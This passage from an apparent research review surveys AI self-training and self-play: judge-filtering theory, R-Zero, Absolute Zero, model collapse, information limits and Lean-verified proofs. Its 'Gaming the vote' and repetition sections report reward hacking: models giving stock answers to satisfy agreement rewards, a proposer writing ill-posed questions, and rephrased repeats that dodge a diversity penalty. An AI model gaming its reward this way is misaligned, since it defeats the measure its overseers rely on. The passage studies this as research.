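where η sets the size of the training steps and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. Wrong answers die out if t is greater than f and take over if it is smaller. Nothing changes if the two are equal, or if w is 1 because the solver is never right. In an experiment, Rad and colleagues trained a small model on Python problems and deliberately corrupted its scores. Accuracy switched from rising to falling at about the point where t and f were equal.

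In this theory, training with any judge that is even slightly better than chance eventually leads to the same result as training with a perfect one, only more slowly. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested part of this with incomplete program tests that sometimes passed faulty code. The share of wrong answers did not grow, as the theory predicts, but in two of three cases it stayed flat instead of shrinking. Nearly half of the undeserved reward went to real bugs, which were concentrated on particular tasks. This points to a weakness in using average values of t and f, because a judge can be better than chance overall but worse than chance on one kind of problem, where training would do harm.

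### Does the gain grow with the model?

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the judge's contribution as the generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy of a model's answers after it uses its own judgements to select among them, minus the accuracy before. In the example above, the gap is 23 points for the stronger solver and 11 for the weaker one. The paper also defines a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. Going from 30% to 53% removes a third of the errors, and so does going from 90% to 93.3%.

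They tested base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with up to 72 billion weights. Each model wrote 128 answers to each maths problem and judged every answer once. With some ways of judging, such as reasoning first and then giving a score out of ten, the relative gap grew roughly with the logarithm of the computation used in pre-training, so each tenfold increase added about the same amount to the gap.

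The absolute gap showed no such trend. In one comparison of four Qwen-2 models, scoring answers out of ten added 0.6, 2.8, 2.0 and 2.1 points, from the smallest model to the largest. The larger models made fewer errors to begin with but removed a larger share of them. The smallest models in the study gained nothing from nearly every method of judging answers, even though they solved some of the problems.

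To see why, Song and colleagues used different models as solver and judge. A stronger judge widened the gap when the solver stayed the same, while a stronger solver narrowed it when the judge stayed the same, because the stronger solver's errors were harder to detect. When one model fills both roles, an increase in competence has both effects, and they partly cancel.

The kind of task mattered as much as the model. On trivia questions the gap was below one point at every size, even as accuracy rose from 14% to 41%. A model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise the right answer either. Checking a finished Sudoku grid is much easier than filling one in, but the model still has to be able to carry out the check, and on small four-by-four puzzles only models with about 70 billion weights gained much. Qwen-2 with 72 billion weights solved 9% of the puzzles, and 26% of the answers it selected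 were right, while the version with 7 billion gained nothing.

### Knights and knaves

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby et al., 2026) compares training models on their own judgements with training them on true answers. It uses puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says, "Bob and I are both knaves." She can't be a knight, because her statement would then be true and make her a knave. So she is a knave, her statement is false, and Bob must be a knight. Each puzzle has one solution, which a program can check, and adding people makes it harder. There are four possible combinations of knights and knaves with two people, and 256 with eight.

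The models came from Google's Gemma 3 family and had 1, 4 and 12 billion weights (1B, 4B and 12B). The researchers supplied puzzles with two or three people, and the same model acted as solver and judge. It wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution 16 times. In the standard setting, a solution counted as right if at least 60% of the verdicts were favourable and as wrong if at least 60% were unfavourable. The researchers discarded the rest, paired solutions judged right with solutions judged wrong, and trained the model to make the ones judged right more probable.

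In another version, the judge also explained what was wrong and the solver revised its solution. For comparison, the researchers used oracle supervision, which replaces the model's verdicts with the true answers. They tested every model on new puzzles with two to eight people.

| Model | Before training | Own verdicts, one round | Own verdicts with revision | True answers, one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
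| 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

With one round of plain judging, the 1B model achieved only 13% of the gain that true answers gave it, while the 4B and 12B models achieved similar shares, 62% and 59%. With revision, the 12B model did better than the 4B model, achieving 87% of the possible gain compared with 72%.

The 1B model's small gain may not be real. It improved at only one of the four thresholds the researchers tried for accepting a solution. At the other three, its accuracy fell to between 5.6% and 6.5%, while the 4B model improved at all four. The table shows the best threshold for each model, and choosing it requires test results that a closed loop would not have. The 12B model's near match with true answers is also less impressive than it looks, because true answers added only six points.

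Qi and colleagues also measured t and f, using 50 right and 50 wrong solutions for each model. The 4B judge accepted 52% of the right solutions and 42% of the wrong ones, while the 1B judge accepted 32% and 30%. On the easy puzzles they trained on, the 4B model was right about 62% of the time and the 1B model about 21%. With these numbers, the filtering formula gives an accepted set that is 67% right for the 4B model and 22% right for the 1B model. The samples are small, and even the 4B judge's ten-point gap between right and wrong solutions could be due to chance.

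The training also used the rejected solutions, so the accepted set alone matters less than how often a pair with one right and one wrong solution is in the correct order. The same rates imply that this happens about 60% of the time with the 4B judge and 52% with the 1B judge, which is close to chance.

A model also needs competence to revise solutions well. When the 4B model revised a sample of 100 solutions once, it corrected 27 wrong ones and spoiled 12 right ones, raising the number of right solutions from 59 to 74. The 1B model spoiled about as many solutions as it corrected.

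### More rounds and harder puzzles

A second stage of training, on puzzles with four or five people, brought the 4B model to 44.8%, its best result without true answers. It reached 53.3% with true answers in both stages, and also with its own verdicts in the first stage and true answers in the second. In this experiment, self-training could replace labelled training in the first stage but not in the second.

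Repeating the process on the same easy puzzles produced smaller gains each time. The first round raised the 4B model's accuracy from 31.0% to 40.7%, and the second raised it to 43.3% at best. A third round raised it to 44.1% at one threshold but lowered it at the other three, in one case to 40.4%. Even the successful rounds hardly changed how often at least one of 32 attempts was right, which suggests the model was mostly becoming more consistent at finding solutions it could already reach.

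Some of the improvement carried over to harder puzzles. After one round of training on easy puzzles, the 4B model's accuracy on puzzles with six to eight people rose from 10.3% to 17.5%. After the second stage it still solved only about 21%, compared with 28% when both stages used true answers. Training on general maths questions helped less. Accuracy rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and slipped from 89.2% to 89.0% on GSM8K. Qi and colleagues think the model's judge could not reliably tell sound solutions to maths questions from plausible but flawed ones, although they could not rule out other causes.

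### Solving well and judging well

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (February 2026) found that getting better at solving problems often does not make a model better at judging solutions. This makes a self-training loop less promising than it would be if the second skill improved with the first. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on maths problems, rewarding one copy of each model for solving problems and another only for judging its own solutions correctly. They then tested both copies on six sets of maths problems and on judging a different model's solutions.

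| Model size | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to judge | Judging, before training | Judging, after training to solve | Judging, after training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training models to solve problems barely changed how well the smallest model judged, made the middle one a worse judge, and made the largest a better one. Training them to judge improved judging at every size. Models trained to judge also solved problems about as well as those trained to solve them, and the 7B version used about a quarter as much text per problem. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the 1.5B and 7B models their best averages, 22.7% and 40.3%.

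The experiment rewarded the model's judging by comparing its verdicts with an answer key, so it was not a closed loop. It shows how to get more from correct answers, but not how to improve a model without them. It also covers only mathematics and fairly small models.

Chen and colleagues add that self-verification does not naturally improve with size, citing Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025). *When Does Verification Pay Off?* tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured judges as above, by the share of accepted answers that is right minus the solver's accuracy. Larger models gave more correct verdicts overall. But models that were better at solving also accepted more of their own wrong answers, and they gained no more from checking themselves than weaker models did. The better solvers were more useful as judges of models from other families. This fits the table above, where larger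 untrained models are better at judging another model's work.

These results seem to conflict with the trend that Song and colleagues found, but Song's team tested base models, while the weakest gains from self-checking in the later study came from reasoning models. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek's models, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A plausible explanation is that a model that checks its work as it goes has already corrected the errors it can detect, which leaves fewer to find in a separate round of judging. This is unproven, because a phrase like "let me check" doesn't guarantee that the model checked anything.

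### Is there a competence threshold?

Qi and colleagues suggest that a model must start at about 30% accuracy on knights and knaves puzzles before its verdicts help more than they harm. Several other results suggest that a model needs some minimum level of ability to improve itself. GPT-2 could not start the process that worked for GPT-J, and only the largest models gained much on sudoku.

But size is a poor measure of the threshold. The team repeated the knights-and-knaves experiment with a 7B Qwen2.5 model, which is larger than the 4B Gemma. It started at 17.3% and gained only two points using its own verdicts, compared with 13 using true answers. Other researchers have reported self-improvement in models as small as 1.5B. No size tested was enough for self-improvement on trivia. The wording of the judge's prompt also matters, since a 27B Gemma model correctly judged between 68% and 90%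 of knights-and-knaves solutions depending on the prompt.

The filtering formula suggests that a model can improve itself on a given kind of task only if the solver is right often enough to provide something to learn from and the judge accepts right answers clearly more often than wrong ones. A more competent model meets both conditions on more tasks, including harder ones. But it has less to gain on tasks it has nearly mastered, especially if it already catches its visible mistakes while solving them. The tasks where self-improvement helps therefore get harder as models improve, and no single level of competence makes it work on every task.

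This supports part of Schaul's optimism about recent progress, because a more competent model has a better starting point. But for the gains to compound, each round would also have to make the next one more productive. The 4B Gemma model met one condition for this, because its judge became better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. After one round, it accepted 62% of right solutions and 18% of wrong ones, so t/f rose from 1.2 to 3.4. Yet the second round added only 2.6 points, compared with 9.7 in the first.

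Song and colleagues saw the same pattern in models with 7 to 72 billion weights. The models' generation-verification gaps shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. All of these models are far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, which should be able to start on much harder tasks. But in these experiments, the more competent models did not keep improving for more rounds.

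## What happens when a model trains on problems and answers it wrote itself?

Nearly all the experiments in the previous section gave the model problems that people had written. In 2025 several research groups had models write the problems too, then answer them and train on the results, which the researchers call self-play. The "zero data" that the papers often advertise refers only to the last stage of training. Every base model had already learned from human text, and people still wrote the instructions and chose the rewards.

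Some papers use "self-play" for a different method, in which a model competes with its earlier versions to write answers more like a fixed set of human ones. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is a form of imitation. The methods below don't use a set of human answers as a target.

### One round of self-play

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, make two copies of one base model, a Challenger that writes maths questions and a Solver that answers them. The Challenger trains first, while the Solver stays fixed. Its instructions ask for a new competition problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The Solver answers each question ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of answers that agree with it, the Challenger earns

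1 − 2|p − 1/2|

minus a penalty if the question resembles others in the same batch. A question on which five of the ten answers agree earns the full point, one with six earns 0.8, and one with ten earns nothing. The formula assumes that the Solver learns most from problems it gets right about half the time. Nobody knows how often it is right, so agreement takes the place of accuracy.

The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times. The software keeps a question if three to seven of the answers agree, and labels it with the most common answer. More agreement suggests the question is too easy, and less suggests it is too hard or makes no sense.

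In the last stage, the Solver trains on the questions that remain. An answer earns one point if it matches the label and nothing otherwise. The next round starts from the updated Challenger and Solver.

### Marking by computer and marking by vote

Three months earlier, *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had described another design, in which software checks the model's answers by running code. The model proposes a short program and an input, and the software runs the program to find the output. It rejects programs that crash, use risky packages or give different outputs on two runs. It then hides one part of the task, and the model has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.

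Absolute Zero trains one model both to propose tasks and to solve them. The proposer gets no reward for a task the solver always solves or always fails. For any other task, the reward is one minus the solver's success rate, so it is highest for tasks the solver only occasionally solves. Training started from a single program that returns its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues say it could have started without any program.

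The table gives the main results. Absolute Zero's scores are averages over coding and maths tests, while R-Zero's are averages over seven sets of maths problems, so only the gains are roughly comparable.

| Method | Base model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 40.1 | 53.3 |
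| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5 7B | 39.8 | 46.8 |
| Absolute Zero | Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| R-Zero | Qwen3 4B | 42.6 | 49.1 |
| R-Zero | Qwen3 8B | 49.2 | 54.7 |
| R-Zero | OctoThinker 3B | 26.6 | 29.3 |
| R-Zero | OctoThinker 8B | 36.4 | 38.5 |

R-Zero's figures were measured after three rounds. Absolute Zero has no separate rounds, because the model proposes and solves tasks at every training step. On tasks like those they trained on, its 7B and 14B coding models were still improving after 200 steps, while the 3B model had levelled off.

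These are substantial gains for models that received no new problems from people. The 7B coding model's maths score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code. Its overall average was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected. R-Zero's 4B model scored 79.6% on the MATH benchmark, close to the 80.8% that the same model scored when trained on human-labelled problems.

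The gains depended heavily on the base model. Absolute Zero helped larger coding models more, but R-Zero helped the 4B Qwen model slightly more than the 8B one. Model family mattered more than size. Qwen models gained 5.5 to 13.2 points, while Llama 3.1 and the Llama-derived OctoThinker models gained 2.1 to 3.2.

Both loops are closed by Schaul's definition once they start. But only Absolute Zero has an independent signal of correctness, like the rules of the game in AlphaZero. R-Zero relies on the Solver's own answers. R-Zero also needs questions with short answers that software can count as votes, so *G-Zero* (2026) takes another approach to open-ended writing.

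### Longer runs

Stopping after three rounds made R-Zero look better than it would have after more. When Huang, Yu and colleagues continued the training, a model with 0.6 billion weights did best after one round and the 4B model did best after three, and both then got worse. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds and compared it with their own version, which penalises the Challenger for repeating itself.

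| Average maths score | Before | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, 4B | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 |
| R-Diverse, 4B | 42.6 | 50.7 | 52.6 |
| R-Zero, 8B | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 |
| R-Diverse, 8B | 49.2 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

By round five, R-Zero's 4B model had lost nearly all its gains. R-Diverse was still improving, but five rounds is a short run. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran six methods for 15 rounds on the same 4B model. They included R-Zero, R-Diverse, Absolute Zero and STaR, the method from the previous section that uses an answer key. All six improved, levelled off and then declined, so reliable marking was not enough to prevent the decline.

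Gains also level off in other designs. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, tested EasyRL, a semi-supervised method that repeatedly trains a model on answers it has labelled itself. By the third round, a 1.5B model's score had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 and a 7B model's from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds added little or made the models worse.

*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026), a study at Meta, reports the steepest fall. Lin trained a 7B Qwen model on programming problems, giving it a point for each program that passed its tests. Its success rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell close to zero by step 200. This was a single run, but the success rate also rose and then fell in series of shorter runs with several random seeds. With a newer training method, which scores each answer relative to others for the same problem,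 the 7B model averaged 20.7% at the end of these series, compared with 11.8% under the original method. Within each short run, however, its score still dropped about 17 points from its peak.

Lin's result shows that repeated training on a model's own answers can ruin the model, even when people set the problems and a program marks the answers. The problems and tests came from outside the model, so the result isn't evidence about problems a model wrote itself, though these may make the damage worse.

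### Sharpening

One explanation for both the early gains and their limit is sharpening, in which training concentrates probability on answers the model already favours. Suppose a model answers a question with 12 on 50% of attempts, 15 on 30% and 20 on the rest. Rewarding agreement with the most common answer makes 12 more likely. If each round squares the three probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, the probability of 12 rises to 66% after one round and 87% after two.

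If 12 is right, the model has become much more reliable without finding an answer it couldn't already give. If 15 is right, the model's accuracy on this question falls from 30% to 24% and then to 11%. Over many questions, accuracy on a single attempt approaches the accuracy of the original majority vote and then stops rising. This is roughly what happened to PaLM in the previous section. It could also explain why Qwen models gained more than Llama models, if pre-training had left Qwen models with more questions they could answer correctly but not reliably.

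Wang and colleagues looked for this narrowing in a 15-round run of R-Zero. At five points in the run, the model wrote eight solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

| | Round 2 | Round 4 (peak) | Round 8 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on one attempt | 41.6% | 43.0% | 38.3% | 28.9% |
| Right at least once in eight | 73.8% | 75.4% | 68.6% | 55.6% |
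| Different correct solutions per problem | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

Sharpening can explain the loss of alternative solutions but not the fall in accuracy on one attempt, because sharpening alone would leave the model about as accurate as its original majority vote. Something must also have changed which answers the model favoured. Lin similarly suggests that early training sharpens useful habits from pre-training, while later training narrows the model around brittle patterns that happened to earn rewards.

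### Gaming the vote

A system "hacks" its reward when it raises the score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. A reward for agreement is easy to hack, because a Solver that gives the same answer to every question always agrees with itself. Lin relays a 2025 report that models trained for a long time on self-consistency learned to ignore the question and give a stock answer. R-Zero has some protection against this extreme case because it discards questions on which nearly all of the Solver's answers agree.

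The Challenger can exploit the vote too. Suppose it writes a question about the number of triangles in a figure but provides no figure. The Solver guesses, and four of its ten answers happen to be 8. The question earns 0.8, as much as a well-posed problem of suitable difficulty, and enters the training set with 8 as its label. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Skill Self-Play* that rewards for medium difficulty often produce badly posed tasks like this one.

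R-Zero's labels became less accurate over successive rounds. Huang, Yu and colleagues used GPT-4o to check a sample from each of the first three rounds and found that 79% of the labels were right in the first, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. This was partly because the questions were becoming harder. The Solver from the first round answered 59% of the first set correctly but only 47% of the third. A Challenger that does its job well therefore gives the Solver questions on which the Solver's vote is less reliable.

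But wrong labels don't fully explain the decline. In a second check, with Gemini as the grader, the 0.6B model began to get worse when 71% of its labels were right, while the 4B model was still improving at 49%.

A model can learn from labels that are wrong half the time, as an invented example shows. Suppose it answers 100 questions ten times each, and five of the ten answers to each question match the label. On the 50 questions with a correct label, 250 right answers earn a point and 250 wrong answers don't. On the other 50, 250 wrong answers earn a point and 250 answers don't, and suppose 50 of the answers that don't are right. In total, 250 of 300 right answers earn a point, or 83%, compared with 250 of 700 wrong answers, or 36%. In the terms of the previous section, t is well above f, so training should help on average. On the 50 questions with a wrong label, however, training rewards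 only wrong answers. If those questions have something in common, the model will become steadily worse at that kind of problem.

Huang, Yu and colleagues also tried R-Zero with one model in both roles. The model did best after one round, and the accuracy of its labels fell from 63% to 33% by the third. They suspect a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but it checks the model's answers by running Python code.

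### Questions that only look different

R-Zero penalises a question for sharing words with other questions in the same batch. The Challenger can avoid the penalty by changing the story, such as by replacing a puzzle about the legs of chickens and rabbits with one about the wheels of different vehicles. It can also repeat a question from an earlier round, because the penalty covers only the current batch.

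Li, He and colleagues found both kinds of repetition. They asked GPT-4o whether each new question was essentially the same as one of its three closest predecessors. The share of repeats in R-Zero rose from 71% to 84% over the run, even as the Challenger's penalty for repetition fell. Its questions scored better on the measure of variety while becoming less varied, which is a failure of coverage in Schaul's terms.

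R-Diverse keeps a memory of all earlier questions. A separate coding model translates each question into a short Python program with neutral variable names, so that a question about chickens and one about vehicles produce nearly the same code if they require the same calculation. A second outside model turns the program into a list of numbers, and the Challenger loses points if the list is close to those of earlier questions. About 30% of the Solver's practice consists of earlier questions, which helps it retain old skills.

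With this design, the share of repeats fell from 59% to 53%. Removing the memory-based penalty lowered the 4B model's final score from 52.6 to 49.6, and removing the comparison of underlying programs lowered it to 50.5. Since R-Diverse still takes its labels from a majority vote, these results are good evidence that lost variety was part of R-Zero's problem. It can't have been the whole problem, because R-Diverse also declined in the 15-round test.

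### Model collapse

In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues reported in Nature that models degrade when each generation trains on text from the one before. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, the models gradually lose information about the original data's true distribution and variety. Rare subjects disappear first. If 1% of a model's sentences concern some unusual subject and its successor trains on 100 randomly chosen sentences, there is a 37% chance that the subject won't appear. A successor trained without the subject is unlikely to write about it, so later generations can't recover it.

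In another paper from 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that collapse is avoidable if each generation adds its text to the original human data instead of replacing it. The experiment had been widely read as showing that artificial data would poison future models. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites other work in which even a tiny share of artificial data did harm, including to larger models. Gerstgrasser's group tested whether errors keep growing from one generation to the next, while the other work tested whether more data still makes a model better. Keeping human data in the mix can stop the errors from growing without ensuring that more data still helps.

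Self-play differs from these experiments because it selects which answers to train on. There is no reason to expect a model to improve by imitating all its own text, but Absolute Zero reinforces only answers that a computer has confirmed. Huang, Yu and colleagues nevertheless suspect a form of collapse in R-Zero, since bad labels alone couldn't explain its decline. The shrinking range of solutions in the 15-round run is equally consistent with collapse and sharpening, and none of these experiments distinguishes between the two.

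### Learnable information

Two papers from 2026 try to bring these causes together by asking how much each round gives the model to learn. Both draw on Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They consider the shortest description of some data that a learner with limited computing power could use. It has two parts, a program P that captures the patterns and a list of corrections for whatever the program fails to predict. The learner chooses P to minimise

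length of P + average of log(1/P(x))

where P(x) is the probability the program gives to the data. The length of the best program is the "epiplexity", or learnable structure, and the corrections count as noise. One sentence repeated a million times has little of either. A million coin tosses are nearly all noise. A book of varied proofs contains a great deal of structure. The split depends on the learner, because a pattern that is too hard for a small model to find is noise as far as that model is concerned.

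In March 2026, Liu, Qi and colleagues argued in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that self-play lasts only if the learnable structure in its data keeps increasing. When they measured this structure during self-play on the same kinds of coding task as Absolute Zero, it fluctuated sharply instead of rising, while the solver got worse and the proposer's tasks became more alike. The experiments were small, and Liu and colleagues call them diagnostic.

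Wang and colleagues followed in September with a cheaper measure. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers. They then test how well it predicts the next round's text. The "learnable information gain" is the average prediction error on the new text minus the average error on the old. If the small model fits the old text perfectly, this equals

KL(new‖old) + H(new) − H(old)

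where KL measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one, and H is entropy, a measure of variety. The gain is near zero when a round resembles the last one, and a loss of variety pulls it down.

In the long R-Zero run, the gain reached zero in round three and accuracy peaked in round four. Across the six methods, the gain fell below a warning level one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two rounds in a row with low gain raised average final accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, 0.8 points below the average peak. This stopping rule is useful in practice because it needs no answer key.

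The measure is better at warning of a decline than at explaining it. It detects text that is new to the small model, whether or not the text is true, so a round of new but nonsensical text would score well. A warning before the peak also doesn't prove that a lack of new material caused the decline. Lin's model collapsed while training on problems from an outside source, which suggests that continued training can do harm for other reasons too.

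### Can a closed loop add information?

There is a more general argument that self-play can't work at all. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) states it with the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem. Let X be something the model is supposed to learn about, Z the model's current state and Y the data it generates. If Y depends only on Z and on random numbers unrelated to X, then

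I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. The model's writing can't contain more information about X than the model did. Training on it can't add any, and in practice some is lost each time.

Suppose a model has to guess whether a coin in a sealed box shows heads. It can write a million essays about the coin and train on all of them, and its guess will still be right half the time.

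The paper also describes a judge that trained on its own earlier verdicts. It became stricter every round and eventually rejected nearly everything, although each criticism looked reasonable. The self-play judge mentioned in the first section became more lenient instead. Without an outside reference, a judge can drift in either direction, and nothing inside the training loop reveals the drift.

The theorem is correct, but it measures information as it would appear to someone with unlimited computing power. Given the number 8,051, that person could immediately work out its factors, 83 and 97, so being told them would add no information. Anyone else has to put in work to find them, and may be better at factoring afterwards.

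A model in a closed loop can generate problems that it might not have been able to solve, along with their correct answers. For example, a proposer can multiply 83 by 97 and give the solver the product, 8,051, to factor. This works because multiplying is easier than factoring. Absolute Zero uses the same asymmetry when it runs a program forwards and has the model work backwards from the output.

Finzi and colleagues conclude that computation can create information for a learner with limited resources. They use AlphaZero as an example. By traditional measures of information, the finished system contains almost nothing beyond the rules of the game and a short learning algorithm, yet its large network contains many strategies that nobody programmed. Mathematicians likewise derive new results from axioms without making any observations. Finzi and colleagues add that learnable structure isn't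 always useful for a particular task.

The argument against closed loops therefore applies to facts about the outside world, such as the coin, the result of an experiment or what people currently prefer, but not to working out what follows from rules or facts the system already has. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, which is sceptical of self-improvement, no longer makes stronger versions of the argument. It now says that information theory sets an upper limit but doesn't determine which method works within that limit. It also says that a loop needs some way for its current model to be proved wrong.

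R-Zero failed because its votes, questions and training method were poor ways of working out answers, not because it reached the ceiling. The answers to well-posed maths questions follow from the questions, so the loop could have worked out far more than it did.

### Remedies, and which of them open the loop

The decline seems to come later in larger models. R-Zero's 0.6B model peaked after one round and its 4B model after three. By round five, the 4B model had lost 95% of its gain, while the 8B model had lost about 30%. These are small models by the standards of 2026, and no run described here went beyond round five with a model larger than 8B. Liu and colleagues propose letting the model grow during training, with more weights or more time to think, so that it can learn harder material. The loop stays closed if the same model grows, but replacing it with a larger pre-trained model would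 bring in whatever that model had learned from human text.

They also want the roles to improve one another. A weak proposer and judge can train a stronger solver, because setting and checking a problem are often easier than solving it. The solver's ability should then pass to the proposer and judge, so they can set and check harder problems. This doesn't open the loop either. It is also risky, since R-Zero did worse when one model both proposed and solved the problems. Sharing ability between roles is probably safer where something other than the model checks the answers, as in Absolute Zero.

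Huang, Cheng and colleagues combine such checks with more variety. Their proposer draws on a library of "skills", each with instructions, examples and a program that tests whether a task is valid. After every round, the system repairs skills that produced bad tasks, removes obsolete ones and adds new ones based on its own unguided attempts. The method improved models by up to 42.9 points on using software tools and 12.0 on logic puzzles. Without the library, self-play produced no valid logic puzzles. The checks give the loop an independent signal, as proof checkers do in mathematics, but they don't supply new facts about the world. R-Diverse is a borderline case because the two outside models that compare its questions bring in some knowledge from their own training.

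Self-training clearly stops being a closed loop only when new material comes in from outside. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), the model writes and answers questions that require a search engine, so each round can draw on documents it has never seen. The resulting search agents matched or beat strong agents trained on human questions and answers. SPICE, a 2025 method, bases its questions on a collection of documents. Wang and colleagues used their measure to decide when to stop their own version of self-play, then added outside problems similar to those the model was getting wrong. The model's average maths score rose further, from 53.6 to 55.7.

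Outside material also helps with variety, even for much stronger models. Yu and colleagues asked several leading models to write 1,000 questions each and estimated how many distinct kinds of question each set contained. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 produced about 12 kinds and GPT-5.5 about 11. When the researchers supplied an existing dataset as a source of ideas, the number rose to 29.

A fixed collection of documents can also stop being useful once the model has learned what it can from them. Liu and colleagues therefore want the system to search for new material in each round, guided by its latest failures. To do this, it would have to identify gaps in its knowledge and turn them into search queries, which they consider a hard and unsolved problem.

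## What does machine-checked mathematics show?

Mathematics is the most favourable case for a closed loop, because finding theorems requires no new facts from outside and a computer can check a finished proof without relying on anyone's judgement. A loop that failed in mathematics would probably fail in other kinds of language too. Success is harder to generalise from, because little other work can be checked so reliably.

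### How Lean checks a proof

According to an explainer in the Hindustan Times, Lean began at Microsoft in the early 2010s as a tool for verifying that software works as intended, and mathematicians later adopted it. They write definitions, statements and proofs as code and collect finished work in a shared library called Mathlib.

Users usually build a proof in Lean one step at a time. Lean shows what remains to be proved, and the user applies a "tactic", a small program that changes the goal or splits it into simpler ones. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Euclid's theorem that there is always a prime larger than any given number n. One tactic defines p as the smallest factor above 1 of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Two goals then remain. The first is to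 prove that p is prime, which holds because the smallest factor above 1 of any number is prime. The second is to prove that p is larger than n. If it were not, p would divide both n! and n! + 1, so it would also divide their difference, which is impossible because that difference is 1.

Lean combines the tactics into a "proof term", a single object that records the argument from axioms to conclusion. A small part of the program, the kernel, then checks that this term is a valid proof of the statement. A faulty tactic or a language model's mistake can waste time, but it can't get an invalid proof accepted unless the kernel has a bug. As a safeguard, programmers have written kernels in several languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

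A sound kernel never accepts a wrong answer, so f in the earlier filtering formula is zero. Even a solver that succeeded once in a million attempts would train only on valid proofs. The kernel also stays the same while the model changes, so it can't become more lenient the way the self-play judge in the first section did.

### What the kernel can't settle

A valid proof may still prove the wrong statement. Left to Solve, a website that a French student launched in November 2026, lets anyone set an AI agent to work on open problems and checks the results in Lean. Within days it reported 2,616 solutions, but Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* notes that some were valid proofs of problems that had been mistranslated into Lean. People still have to compare the formal statement with the question they meant to ask, though this is much less work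 than reading the proof because the statement is usually short.

The kernel's verdict also contains little information. The kernel rejects a proof with one missing step just as it rejects nonsense, so a learner that never finishes a proof gets no guidance from it. It also doesn't rank theorems by importance, so a system that earned a point for every new theorem could keep earning points indefinitely by proving that 1 + 1 = 2, that 1 + 2 = 3, and so on.

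So Lean nearly solves the problem of feedback, but coverage still depends on whoever chooses the statements. There are few to choose from at the frontier, since only 1,939 of the 57,410 open problems listed in Left to Solve, about 3%, already have a statement in Lean. Google DeepMind has started its own catalogue, Formal Conjectures. The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, counts it as a milestone in the language's history.

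### Schaul's thought experiment

Schaul's 2024 example uses the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … wherever that sum converges. Mathematicians extend the function to other complex numbers, and it is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, every other zero has real part 1/2. If this is true, it puts the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given value can differ from the standard estimate.

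Schaul imagines a closed system containing an agent that reads and writes mathematical statements and proofs. The system also has a proof checker such as Lean, a collection C of theorems and conjectures, and an initially empty collection L of lemmas, smaller results that help to prove larger ones. The agent earns one point for each new verified proof of a statement in C. An observer outside the system watches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

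The agent writes a proof and the checker accepts or rejects it. The agent can also write new statements and add them to L. Suppose ten conjectures in C depend on the same intermediate fact. An agent that proves this fact once and stores it can prove all ten with less work, so training favours lemmas that are useful in many proofs. With more lemmas, the agent can prove a larger share of C, and it learns from each success. Eventually the verified mathematics includes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the observer stops the system.

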